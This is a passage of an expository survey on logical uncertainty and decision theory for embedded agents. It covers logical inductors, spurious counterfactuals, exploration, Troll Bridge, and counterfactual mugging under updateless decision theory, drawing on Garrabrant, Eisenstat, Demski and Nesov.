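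The two failures differ in that the proof-based agent relies on a true theorem, although the theorem is true only because the agent acts on it. The inductor's estimate of 0.01 is wrong, and it persists because nobody can collect on bets against it.

### A repair, and why it does not go far enough

Sam Eisenstat replied to Garrabrant that an inductor would take the 10 if it had two extra properties: its prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" exactly on every day, and it gives probability 1 to anything already proved. "If the agent takes 10, its utility is 1" has a very short proof, so the inductor must give probability 0 to "the agent takes 10 and its utility is not 1". If "the agent takes 10" has a price of 0.02, then so does "the agent takes 10 and its utility is 1". The ratio of the two prices is 1 however small they are, and the rich trader can't move one without the other.

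Eisenstat did not think this solved the general problem. An inductor is useful to a decision-maker mainly when it can't prove in time what each action would cause and has to generalize from experience. For example, the payoff may depend on how a rival program of similar power responds. In such cases no proof fixes the ratio, so the rich trader can move it again.

Another reader asked whether one could add wealthy traders who bet on every action, so that no action's price fell too low. Eisenstat answered that this would not bankrupt the misleading trader, because its contracts lapse whenever the agent takes the 5, whatever the market expected. The trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10. He also granted that a trader with most of the wealth is a worst case. Researchers in this area tend to look for the worst behaviour the criterion allows, because nobody can analyse the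 dynamics of an inductor very precisely.

The general problem is how to reason about *counterpossibles*, questions about what would hold if something logically impossible were true. If the agent's program outputs 5 today, then "the agent takes 10 today" contradicts the axioms that describe the program, just as a false claim about a digit of π contradicts the axioms of arithmetic. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* starts from the premise that a theory of choice for agents that are part of their surroundings has to answer such questions. It discusses two attempts, one using causal graphs and one using proof search.

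Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if the theorem were false could have answered that some elliptic curves are not modular. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, the strict answer is that every statement would follow, including 1 = 2. The earlier answer seems more reasonable, and mathematicians reason this way whenever they explore the consequences of a conjecture they hope to refute.

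Garrabrant and colleagues do not guarantee that an inductor will give the earlier kind of answer, though one might expect it to, at least until the deductive process rules the supposition out. Their theorem about conditioning does not help when the condition conflicts with the axioms, because eventually no plausible worlds are left. A trader's gains count only in plausible worlds, so from then on no trader can exploit the prices, however unreasonable they are.

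Waiting for the refutation doesn't help much, because an inductor learns to give refutable sentences very low prices long before it can refute them. *Counterfactual Induction* points out that this lets traders distort the conditional prices with very little money. It also questions whether people divide one probability by another when they ask how a shock to Estonia's timber supply would affect pencil prices. They seem to imagine the shock and work out what would follow.

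Its alternative measures how hard a claim is to refute. Roughly, the value of B given an impossible A depends on how much adding B shortens the proof of a contradiction. If refuting A alone takes 10,000 symbols, and refuting A together with B takes 200, then B gets a value of at most about 0.02. The resulting numbers need not be probabilities. For example, if exactly one of four events must happen, and the claim "one of these three happens" has a value of ½ for each choice of three, the four values add up to 2. Probabilities would have to add up to 3, because each event belongs to three of the four groups.

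### Making the agent try everything

A more direct remedy is to make the agent take every action now and then. Garrabrant changes the rule as follows, for some small number ε:

- if the price of "the agent takes 5" is below ε, take 5;
- if the price of "the agent takes 10" is below ε, take 10;
- otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional estimate.

Let ε be 0.01. The agent takes 10 whenever the price of "the agent takes 10" drops below 0.01, so it can't keep taking 5 forever. On the days when it takes 10, the conditional contracts are settled, and the rich trader loses 0.99 on each one it sold at 0.01. The trader eventually runs out of money, the estimate for taking 10 rises to 1, and the agent ends up taking 10 on about 99 days in 100. Its average utility is then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.995.

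Proof-based agents have a similar device, the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will not take an action immediately takes it. *Musings on Exploration* finds an exploration step even in some agents without an explicit rule like this. If the axioms prove that the agent won't take an action, they also prove that taking it would have wonderful results, because a false premise implies anything. This gives the agent a reason to take the action.

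An agent that explores will sometimes take harmful actions. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski remarks that such an agent, given a button that destroys the world, would eventually press it. If it explored one day in a hundred, it would probably press the button within a year. He would rather have an agent that experiments only when it judges the information to be worth the loss. This agent can avoid a dangerous button, but it can also avoid a harmless one that it wrongly believes is dangerous. Demski expects that proving it learns well will require assuming either that there are no such traps or that the agent is confident there are none.

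Exploration also creates two ways of taking the same action. The agent may take 10 because it expects more from it or because the exploration clause made it do so, and the consequences can differ. For instance, one may take longer to compute than the other, and other agents may be able to predict only one of them. The agent's only evidence about an action it normally avoids comes from days when it explored. Soares and Fallenstein's agent had the same problem with cosmic rays.

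### A predictor no cleverer than the agent

Garrabrant shows what this can cost with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the inductor itself is the predictor. The agent again takes 5 or 10, but its utility is now

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 · Pₙ(Aₙ = 5)) / 1000.

The agent gets a little more for taking the 10 and much more if the market predicts that it will take the 5. An agent that always takes the 10, and is known to, earns 10/1000 = 0.010, while one that reliably takes the 5 earns (5 + 100)/1000 = 0.105, about ten times as much.

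The exploring agent nevertheless ends up taking 10. Suppose it starts out taking 5 on 99 days in 100, so the price of "the agent takes 5" is 0.99. It usually earns (5 + 99)/1000 = 0.104. Its exploration days are unpredictable, so the price is still 0.99 when it explores by taking 10, and it earns 0.109. It learns that taking 10 earns more and switches. The price of "the agent takes 5" then falls to 0.01, and its usual earnings fall to 0.011. When it explores by taking 5, it earns 0.006, which seems to confirm that switching was right.

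A causal decision theorist would say that the agent is doing nothing wrong. The agent can read the price before it acts, and at any given price the 10 is worth 0.005 more. But conditional estimates were supposed to account for the link between a choice and its prediction, and that link is real over the long run. Exploration hides it because the agent compares its actions using only the days when the predictor was guessing. Without exploration, the rich trader from the original problem would help this agent, although only by luck. It would hold the estimate for 10 near 0, which would keep the agent choosing 5 and earning 0.105.

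A predictor strong enough to foresee the exploration would remove the problem. Exploring with 5 would then earn 0.105 and exploring with 10 would earn 0.010, so the agent would learn to take 5.

The same failure arises in a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agent plays repeatedly against an opponent about as powerful as itself, which tries to do whatever it predicts the agent will do. Suppose both begin by cooperating. Now and then the agent explores by defecting. The opponent can't predict this and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 instead of 2 and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too. From then on, both get 1, and whenever the agent explores by cooperating it gets 0. It never discovers that lasting cooperation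 would earn it 2, because it has only changed its behaviour when the opponent did not expect the change.

The agent could explore in a way that others can predict. *Predictable Exploration* suggests using an earlier, less developed stage of the inductor to decide when to explore, so that any opponent that has run for longer can work out the decision. An agent that made its whole decision at that stage would be more predictable but less intelligent, so the proposal uses the early stage to choose a general plan and leaves the choice of action until later. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes another successor to conditional choice with exploration and lists several of that successor's unsolved problems.

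### Troll Bridge

The bad estimates so far have come from a lack of evidence, but Eisenstat found a case in which an agent reaches a bad estimate by valid proof. Neither the chicken rule nor exploration prevents this. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives his original version, in which an agent has two actions. Action 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 yields 5. The agent takes action 1 if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes action 2.

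Suppose the agent takes action 1. It must have found a proof that action 1 yields 10. The axioms also prove that it takes action 1, because its finished search can be checked step by step, so they prove that it gets 10. It gets 10 only if the axioms are consistent, so the axioms prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only inconsistent axioms can do that, so the axioms are inconsistent and the agent gets 0. This argument can be carried out in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves that action 1 would yield 0.

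Practically every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent and would expect action 1 to yield 10. Eisenstat meant the example as a counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that B would happen if A were true when "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B". Here the short proof leads to the wrong answer. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* offered an improved version of the conjecture, and Eisenstat found a counterexample to that as well.

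The agent's refusal to bet on the consistency of its axioms may seem reasonable, since it acts only on proof and can't prove them consistent. The version known as Troll Bridge lets the agent weigh risks, so lacking a proof no longer justifies the refusal. An agent comes to a bridge guarded by a troll. It gets a utility of 10 for crossing safely and 0 for staying on its own side. If it crosses for a stupid reason, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

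The agent gives probability 1 to whatever its axioms prove and 0 to whatever they refute. If its probability for crossing is 0, it crosses, and if its probability for not crossing is 0, it stays. This is a chicken rule, and it ensures that the agent can condition on both actions. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility and stays if there is a tie. The stupid reason for crossing is the chicken rule. The agent can now reason as follows:

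1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. According to its program, it crossed either because crossing had the higher conditional expected utility or because its probability for crossing was 0.
4. It can't have been the higher utility. Given the proof, the expected utility of crossing was −10, if it was defined at all, and staying was worth 0.
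5. So its probability for crossing was 0, it crossed by the chicken rule, and the troll blew up the bridge. The result is −10.
6. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10.
7. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that crossing leads to −10.

The agent gives this conclusion probability 1 and stays where it is, without weighing the risk of an explosion against the benefit of crossing. If it thought there was a 1% chance that it would cross for the stupid reason, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. The agent would still refuse if the loss from the explosion were only a millionth of a unit, because the argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. An agent that stayed because it seriously doubted its axioms would be behaving sensibly, but this agent stays whatever its starting beliefs, which Demski regards as the sign of the real problem.

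How the agent breaks ties doesn't matter much. If it crosses on a tie, one can add ties to the troll's list of stupid reasons and repeat the proof.

Exploration doesn't help, because the troll also counts crossing at random as a stupid reason. An inductor that explores may cross safely on ordinary days for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop, although the published argument for this case is only a sketch. After that it crosses only when it explores, and the troll blows up the bridge each time, so its experience agrees with the proof. An agent that learned only from rewards, not from proofs, could do better. If it started with a high enough estimate of the value of crossing, it would cross, earn 10 and keep crossing.

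The agent's mistake is to reason as if it were watching itself cross, when it is deciding whether to cross. An observer who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to expect an explosion, since the agent would cross only if something had gone wrong with it. A chess player makes a similar mistake by rejecting a winning sacrifice because only bad players make such sacrifices, and bad players go on to blunder. According to Eisenstat, the proof goes backwards from the action to the reason for it, and from there to a fact about arithmetic that the action can't affect. Methods for reasoning about causes avoid this by cutting the links between an action and whatever produced it before working out what follows. Eisenstat notes that nobody has a good equivalent for logic.

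### What each escape gives up

Line 4 depends on the principle that once the agent has proved that A implies B, its probability for B given A must be 1. The principle can't simply be dropped, because Eisenstat's repair for the 5-and-10 problem also relies on it to stop the rich trader from pricing the 10 at 0.01.

One possible solution is to relax the requirement that the agent respect proofs, so that a proof moves its conditional probabilities most of the way but not all the way. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that this is unprincipled. Every general consideration favours respecting proofs more closely, since an agent that doesn't misses gains it could have had, and the only reason not to is that the agent does better on this one problem.

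Removing the chicken rule instead would no longer guarantee that the agent can condition on every action. The fifth line of the proof above would no longer follow, but the agent would again be vulnerable to spurious proofs like the one that made it take the 5, which are much more common than trolls.

A more radical response gives up the idea that the value of an action is a conditional expectation. The agent instead chooses using a separate set of beliefs about what would happen if it took each action. Demski considers a version with hardly any rules, except that if the agent does take an action, its belief about that action must match what happens. A proof that crossing leads to −10 then needn't lower the value the agent puts on crossing, so the agent may cross because crossing looks best, and line 4 fails. Eisenstat favoured something like this for a long time.

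Demski objects that a bookmaker can make a sure profit from an agent whose beliefs about what would happen differ from its conditional expectations. He adds that such an agent may be unable to learn. Suppose it repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with $1 in the small box and $10 in the large one, and let p be its probability for taking one box. If it treats the contents as fixed, it values one box at 10p and both at 1 + 10p. Some traders bet that one box yields 10 and both yield 1. Suppose the agent then takes one box as an experiment and gets 10. Its value for one box moves to 10, but its value for both moves to 11, because it still believes that the small box would have added 1. It never sees what taking both would have yielded that time, so the traders who bet on 1 probably never get their money back. Contracts conditional on taking both boxes would have refunded them at once. Demski presents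 this as likely rather than proved.

He therefore looks for beliefs that agree with conditional expectations in practice without being defined by them. Suppose the agent's conditional expectations and its separate values are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. Within the argument, the supposed proof lowers the conditional expectation of crossing to −10 but leaves the separate value at 10. The agent could then have crossed because it valued crossing more, in which case the troll would have done nothing. Line 5 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem can't be applied and the proof never appears. The conditional expectation of crossing therefore stays at 10, in agreement with the separate value. This approach gives up the requirement that the two agree even under suppositions that turn out false.

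One could object that the troll might punish any agent whose two measures would differ. Demski replies that the troll would then blow up the bridge under everyone who doesn't choose by conditional expectation, while those who do choose that way never cross. Nobody could get across, so refusing to try would no longer be a mistake.

His other suggestion keeps conditional contracts but gives up the ratio formula for their prices. Traders now build a contract on A given B out of ordinary shares, so a proof that B implies A forces its price to 1. Demski would make the contract a basic item in the market with its own price. It would pay if A and B are both true and return the stake if B is false. Traders would usually push the price towards 1 when they saw such a proof, but they could make an exception for a bridge that had never blown up under an agent who crossed for a good reason. The agent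 would probably still need the chicken rule. Demski thought someone might already have worked out such contracts for logical inductors, but when he, Garrabrant and Eisenstat discussed it, they couldn't quickly reconstruct how.

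## Whether to act as if a logical fact had not been learned

An agent could estimate the value of every action correctly and still do badly because of something it has learned. The usual example is a puzzle from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009). A perfectly honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor has explained all this, and it will never come back. (Nesov's own amounts are $100 and $10,000.)

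Paying now gets the agent nothing. Before the toss, though, a commitment to pay was worth

½ · $100 − ½ · $10 = $45,

and refusing was worth nothing. An agent that heard about the game in advance would have bound itself to pay if it could.

Updateless choice means acting on that earlier comparison even though nobody made a commitment. *Updateless decision theory*, or UDT, tells the agent to choose the policy π that maximizes

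Σ P₀(s) · U(s, π),

where P₀ stands for its beliefs before it learned anything relevant, and then to do whatever the policy prescribes. The agent still looks at the coin, because a policy can prescribe different actions for heads and tails. But the heads world keeps its weight of ½ in the sum after the coin has landed tails. For most decisions this makes no difference. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" is the best policy both before and after one looks out of the window. The two ways of choosing come apart only when the result in one case depends on what the agent would do in another.

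A reply to Nesov gives a more everyday version. Two lottery tickets are left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You are out, so a neighbour buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owe him the $100, although the ticket is now worthless. Other readers objected that you have to keep living next to him, and that his purchase did not depend on predicting that you would repay him.

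Another variant avoids the objection that an agent that pays only loses money. The predictor asks for $10 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that pays in both cases gains $90 either way. An agent that reconsiders after the toss sees that paying now can't affect whether it gets the $100, so it refuses in both cases and gets nothing.

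### A digit instead of a coin

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of π. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $10; if it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided the agent would have paid had it been even. The digit is 8, but an agent that has not computed it assigns even and odd a probability of ½ each, so it values a commitment to pay at $45, as before.

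This version is stranger because, unlike the coin landing heads, the digit being odd was never possible. An agent that pays gives up $10 for the sake of an outcome that contradicts arithmetic.

The predictor's task is harder too. Suppose it uses the next digit, which is a 5. It has to work out what the agent would do if that digit were even. Running the agent's program won't show this, because the program would compute a 5 and never reach the instructions for even digits. Nesov's predictor therefore overwrites the result of that calculation with "even" and runs the rest of the program.

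One commenter replied that there is no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit were even. The answer depends on how the predictor edits the program, and an agent that knew the predictor's method could rewrite itself to get the money. If the predictor only asks what the agent would do on being *told* that the digit is even, it can avoid the problem by running the program on that input. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) runs into the same problem when it tries to define probabilities for mathematical statements, because the predictor has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of π were different. A 2012 suggestion was for the predictor to believe whichever answer has the shorter proof, but Eisenstat's counterexample, described earlier, shows that this answer can be wrong.

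The predictor can avoid editing anything by making its estimate before anyone can compute the digit. It estimates how likely the agent is to pay given that the digit is even. If the digit turns out to be odd, it hands over the $100 with that probability. The estimate can be an ordinary conditional probability because the predictor does not yet know whether the digit is even or odd.

### Garrabrant's hidden bit

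Garrabrant's second obstacle for agents that choose with a logical inductor has this form. Each day there is a new bit bₙ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit before it acts. The predictor is a much more powerful inductor but learns each bit only long afterwards. The agent takes 5 or 10, and its utility is

Uₙ = (Aₙ + bₙ · 100 · Qₙ(Aₙ = 5 | bₙ = 0)) / 1000,

where Qₙ stands for the predictor's prices. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0. Garrabrant's bits are sentences that the axioms leave open, with truth values set at random, but the agent's inductor learns them from its deductive process just as it learns theorems.

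If the predictor knows the agent's policy, the four possible policies earn the following:

| Policy | Utility when b = 0 | Utility when b = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 5 when b = 0, 10 when b = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |
| Take 10 when b = 0, 5 when b = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |

The agent nevertheless learns to take the 10 almost every day. When the bit is 0, the bonus is multiplied by zero, so the 10 is worth 0.005 more than the 5. When the bit is 1, the bonus depends on what the agent would have done if the bit had been 0, which it can no longer influence, so the 10 is again worth 0.005 more. The inductor's estimates are accurate on both kinds of day, and an agent that follows them averages about 0.010.

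The agent earns less this time because it knows the bit. Exploration is not the cause, since Garrabrant makes the predictor strong enough to foresee exploration. An agent that never learned the bit would have to act the same way on both kinds of day. It would find that taking the 5 averages 0.055 and taking the 10 averages 0.010, so it would learn to take the 5 and would earn more than five times as much as the agent that knows the bit.

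Before the bit arrives, the agent can work out that taking 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1 would earn it 0.0575. It therefore wants to bind its later self to that policy. Garrabrant considers it a bad sign for a decision theory if an agent following it would rather switch to another. He also thinks the problem is common. A person without a secret may refuse to answer questions, even though this does her some social harm, so that refusing gives nothing away when she does have one. Poker depends on the same kind of reasoning.

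A Bayesian could solve the problem by returning to her prior and choosing an action for each value of the bit. A logical inductor has no such prior, because its later prices don't come from conditioning its earlier prices on what it has learned. Researchers have tried several technical fixes.

### Why an agent might bind itself

The argument for paying on a digit assumes *dynamic consistency*, the requirement that an agent should not want to restrict its later self's choices. It also assumes that not knowing a digit should be treated like not knowing how a coin landed, and that the agent's early beliefs are good enough to act on. Each of these assumptions can be disputed.

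*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) argues for consistency by considering an agent that writes its own successor. The successor will face the mugging and will be able to compute the digit, which the agent can't do yet. The agent gets whatever the successor wins or loses. The agent only has to decide whether the successor pays in the mugging, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $100 if the digit is odd and loses $10 if it is even. Any agent that thinks odd and even equally likely will accept the bet, so it will write a successor that pays. If the agent would itself refuse to pay after computing the digit, it has a reason to replace itself with one that pays.

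The post describes its conclusion as startling. To be consistent, the agent would always have to follow a fixed set of early probabilities for mathematical statements, even after the digit had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

One can object that the argument shows only why an early agent would bind its successor. It doesn't show that a later, unbound agent is wrong to refuse, since that agent knows more than its earlier self did and has no bargain to keep. A defender can answer that an agent able to rewrite itself would have removed the conflict in advance, so only agents that lacked the foresight or the ability to do so would still refuse. This answer supports the claim that well-designed agents pay, which is weaker than the claim that everyone who meets the predictor ought to pay.

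There is also no proof that an updateless agent would leave its own decision procedure unchanged, as *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) points out.

### Whether a digit is like a coin

Nesov defends the comparison by letting the position of the digit vary. If the predictor picks the position at random, whether the digit there is even or odd is effectively a coin toss, and the world in which the agent gets the $100 is one in which the predictor picked another position. Another example, from the 2012 discussion, is a safe whose combination is the answer to a mathematical problem. Until someone solves the problem, not knowing the answer feels much the same as not knowing what is in the safe.

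But random positions don't settle the case of a single fixed digit. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* distinguishes this case from a coin flip. Updateless reasoning begins with a collection of possible worlds, and the agent learns which of them it is in when it sees the coin. When it computes the digit, it learns about the collection itself. No possible world ever had an odd digit there, so the agent's early estimate of what each policy would earn was mistaken. The commenter tentatively concludes that the agent should not pay.

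A defender can say that the early estimate was reasonable when the agent made it, which is all the $45 requires. This answers the charge that the agent was irrational beforehand, but it doesn't explain why the agent should keep giving weight to the odd digit after finding the error, as it would with the coin.

With a coin, the agent only has to believe that the toss was fair, but with a digit, it has to believe that the predictor did not already know the answer when it made the offer. Otherwise, the predictor could choose a position where the digit is even and collect $10 every time. The agent can protect itself by naming the position before it hears what the game is.

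### The third digit of π

The third digit of π, counting the leading 3, is 4. If the predictor asked for $10 because this digit is even, almost nobody would pay. But a child who has not heard of π would think the digit about equally likely to be odd or even, and could have valued a commitment to pay the $10 at $45.

How easy a digit is depends on the agent, which is a problem for the usual explanation that the third digit is too easy. Someone who knows six digits today might want to commit to paying on the seventh, in case she learns it before she meets the predictor. An agent with enough computing power will one day find the trillionth digit as obvious as the third. If it stops paying at that point, it earns less from such offers as it becomes more capable, and its earlier self would have wanted to prevent this.

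In the discussion of Nesov's follow-up, a critic asked whether he would still pay in progressively simpler versions of the example, where the predictor asked about the 10,000th positive integer instead of the 10,000th digit of π, or about the number 0. Nesov answered that a digit of π has little to do with the rest of what an agent knows, so one can imagine changing it alone. Making 1 an even number would affect nearly everything, but he saw this as a harder case of the same operation.

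It may be better to draw the line at what the agent could have worked out when she would have made the commitment. Anyone who can read the number 206,892,346 can see that it is even, so there was never a time when she understood the question and would have bet on it at 50-50 odds. The trillionth digit of π is different, because an agent can understand the question long before she can answer it. This explains why an adult shouldn't pay on the third digit. But it leaves open whose ignorance counts, since the child may understand the question too.

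Going back to the earliest beliefs has another drawback when other agents do the same. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other. Each would like to commit to driving on before learning anything about the other, because a driver who waits can be forced to swerve. If both commit early, each guessing that the other will give way, they crash. Although early beliefs can protect an agent from manipulation, they can be uninformed guesses about the other agents it deals with.

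The answer can depend on the early beliefs even with a coin. A comment on Nesov's original post describes a second predictor, No-mega, who rewards people who would refuse to pay. If the reward is $100, and the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and the original predictor otherwise, paying is worth 45(1 − p) and refusing is worth 100p. A policy of paying is therefore better only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. An updateless agent uses the value of p from its early beliefs, even after it sees which predictor it has met.

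### Lizards and weekly payments

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that this dependence on early beliefs can stop an agent from learning. Demski's first example uses Nesov's original stakes. The predictor asks for $100 every week because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have brought $10,000 every week to an agent that would have paid on tails. Under the agent's early beliefs, the expected value of paying is ½ · $10,000 − ½ · $100 = $4,950 each week, the same in week 100 as in week 1, so an updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many people to feel foolish eventually, especially if the predictor uses a digit of π instead of a coin.

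Several readers did not. Some thought paying forever was fine, or no different from a single offer with a recurring payment. One reader would always pay in the coin version but leaned towards never paying in the digit version. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already agree, and relied more on a second example.

Suppose an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World, where lizards will give it $10,000 if its policy on Earth is to refuse counterfactual muggings. It then finds itself on Earth, where the predictor asks for $100. By its early beliefs, refusing is worth ½ · $10,000 = $5,000, and paying is worth ½ · $4,950 = $2,475. So it refuses because of the lizards' reward, even though it now knows the lizards do not exist. A one-in-a-million probability of Lizard World would have the same effect if the reward were $10 billion.

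An agent needs broad early beliefs to learn about an unfamiliar world, but broad beliefs include many such possibilities. A critic pointed out that an ordinary Bayesian has a similar problem if she believes in a god who will reward her after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that the Bayesian's evidence can make such a god less likely, while for an updateless agent only the initial probability matters. Another critic suggested that for every world that rewards refusal there may be one that punishes it. Demski doubted that these would cancel exactly, but withdrew his claim that an updateless agent with broad beliefs will probably fail to learn. He said instead that unreal possibilities would probably sway it in many situations unless someone had designed its early beliefs to prevent this.

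### Being updateless only for a while

*Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes a compromise in which an agent changes some of its early probabilities without fully updating on everything it learns. According to a commenter who had worked on the original idea, the agent changes them when it notices a possibility it had never considered, or when it thinks further about how one should set early beliefs.

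Demski calls one simple version *eventual learning*. At time t the agent chooses as an updateless agent would, but uses the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose f(t) = t/10 and the agent learned in week 5 that the coin had landed tails. It keeps paying until about week 50, when it starts to act on its week-5 beliefs. If the predictor tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying indefinitely, because the beliefs it uses always predate the latest toss.

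The same delay would help with Garrabrant's hidden bit. Because the bit is new every day, the agent would act on beliefs that still give each value a probability of ½. It would take the 5 when the bit is 0 and average 0.0575. But this only works if the early beliefs about today's offer are sensible, and an inductor's early prices may not be.

Demski does not insist that rational agents must learn eventually in this sense, and an imaginary opponent in his post argues against the requirement. An agent that foresees in week 1 that it will stop paying in week 50 would rather bind itself to keep paying. One could instead keep the early beliefs fixed and exclude worlds like the lizards' from them, but then one has to explain why reality excludes such worlds. Otherwise, the opponent says, one is advising people to be delusional.

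Demski replies that following the early beliefs is best only if they deserve trust. Calling the coin in the puzzle fair assumes that ½ is the right probability to commit to. A real agent has no such guarantee and may still be working out which early beliefs it endorses. He imagines that we are designing an AI but can't tell which of two sets of early beliefs is ours. If the AI could find out, we would want it to update on the answer.

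A critic objected that updateless choice already lets an agent act on what it learns from a computation. Suppose one envelope contains $100, opening the other costs $10,000, and a long computation shows which is which. An updateless agent's best policy is to do the computation if it has time and open the envelope with the $100, and otherwise to open neither.

Demski answers that this works only when each hypothesis concerns its own world alone. Suppose an agent is equally unsure whether puppies or rainbows matter, but will later find out. Puppies are worth 90 if they matter, and rainbows 100. Following the evidence earns an average of 95, while always making rainbows earns 50. Now suppose that each hypothesis also values what the agent would make in the other world. Always making rainbows then earns 200 half the time, an average of 100, while following the evidence still averages 95. So the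 updateless agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors" and thinks they are hard to keep out of a broad set of early beliefs. He acknowledges that someone who accepts counterfactual mugging could reply that the agent is right to make the rainbows.

### How far to defer

Another of Demski's suggestions treats the two outcomes of the coin as parties to a bargain. Suppose the agent has $500 and will get five offers, each of which pays it $10,000 if the coin lands heads and takes $100 if it lands tails. If the agent maximizes its average wealth, it accepts all five and has nothing left on tails. If it maximizes the product of its wealth in the two cases, as one standard theory of bargaining recommends, it accepts two. It then has $20,500 on heads and $300 on tails, for a product of 6,150,000, compared with 6,100,000 for accepting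 three offers and 0 for accepting five. Demski calls this a toy analysis. The party that pays gets nothing in return, so it has no reason to agree unless the deal is part of a larger one.

One commenter argued that no compromise removes the underlying conflict. An agent cannot tell in general which facts are safe to learn, because a predictor might punish it for learning any of them, including facts about which beliefs it endorses. Demski was willing to assume that such punishments don't occur to get clean results, as long as the resulting theory also performed tolerably when they did. He added that an agent can pay on some occasions and refuse on others, and so get part of both benefits. The commenter accepted this for a series of offers but maintained that the agent must still give up one of the benefits in any single case.

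A reply from December 2025 agrees that an agent can't both follow its early beliefs perfectly and learn, but proposes that the agent keep to its early beliefs about physics and learn from experience about logic. The reply conjectures that a *no-regret* criterion, which limits how far an agent can fall short in the long run of the best it could have done, will imply something like eventual learning, but this has not yet been proved.

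This proposal fits the intuition of the reader who would always pay on the coin but not on the digit. It does not answer the successor argument, because an agent that has yet to compute the digit would still write a successor that pays. How much the agent loses depends on what it learns from. Suppose it meets the predictor many times, with a new digit each time, so that about half the digits are odd. If it compares whole policies, it will find that paying earns $45 a round on average. If it compares only the actions available once it knows the digit, it will find that every payment cost it $10 and learn to refuse.

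## Attempts to give an inductor early beliefs that a later self can use

An agent that makes updateless choices about mathematics acts on beliefs from before it did the relevant calculation. If those beliefs come from a logical inductor, they may be a poor guide, because the exploitation criterion restricts prices only in the long run. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues' result about late digits of π allows any price on day 50 for a claim about the trillionth digit.

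Suppose that on day 50 the inductor prices "the trillionth digit is even" at 0.99 for no good reason. In a counterfactual mugging on that digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.01 × $100 − 0.99 × $10 = −$8.90 instead of $45, so an agent that keeps its day-50 beliefs refuses to pay. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes such early judgements as basically arbitrary.

An inductor has no early beliefs about most situations. It prices only finitely many sentences on any day, while its later self may need to know the value of each action in whatever situation it has reached. An agent that makes one of ten possible observations each day could have any of 10^30 histories after 30 days, far too many for the inductor to have priced sentences about each one early on.

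### Starting from an inductor that has seen no proofs

An early attempt to address both difficulties used a different kind of inductor. *Universal Inductors* defines one as a computable sequence of probability distributions over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. Each place in the string can stand for a sentence, with 1 for true. The distributions meet the exploitation criterion for a deductive process that never proves anything. Conditioning each day's distribution on the theorems proved so far gives an inductor for Peano arithmetic. The post states this and several other properties without proof, on the grounds that the arguments resemble those for ordinary inductors.

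Unlike the inductor in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, a universal inductor is a full probability distribution on every day. It therefore assigns a probability to every combination of sentences, including those about what would follow from theorems it has not yet seen. Its beliefs before any conditioning looked like the state of ignorance from which an updateless agent should make its choices.

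*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* explains why they are not. It describes an agent with two parts. One part lists logical facts, and the other uses the unconditioned distribution to choose a policy, which assigns an action to every list the first part might produce. Suppose the string records whether each digit of π is odd or even. A short program can generate this string. A program for a string that matches it for a million places and then differs has to be longer, because it must also specify the difference. A universal inductor that has run for long enough gives the simpler string much more weight, so after a long run of correct digits it assigns high probability to the next one being correct, even without having been told the axioms of arithmetic. Withholding the theorems from the agent therefore doesn't make it ignorant of the digit. Universal inductors are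 uncertain about which axioms hold, but the mugging requires uncertainty about the output of a computation.

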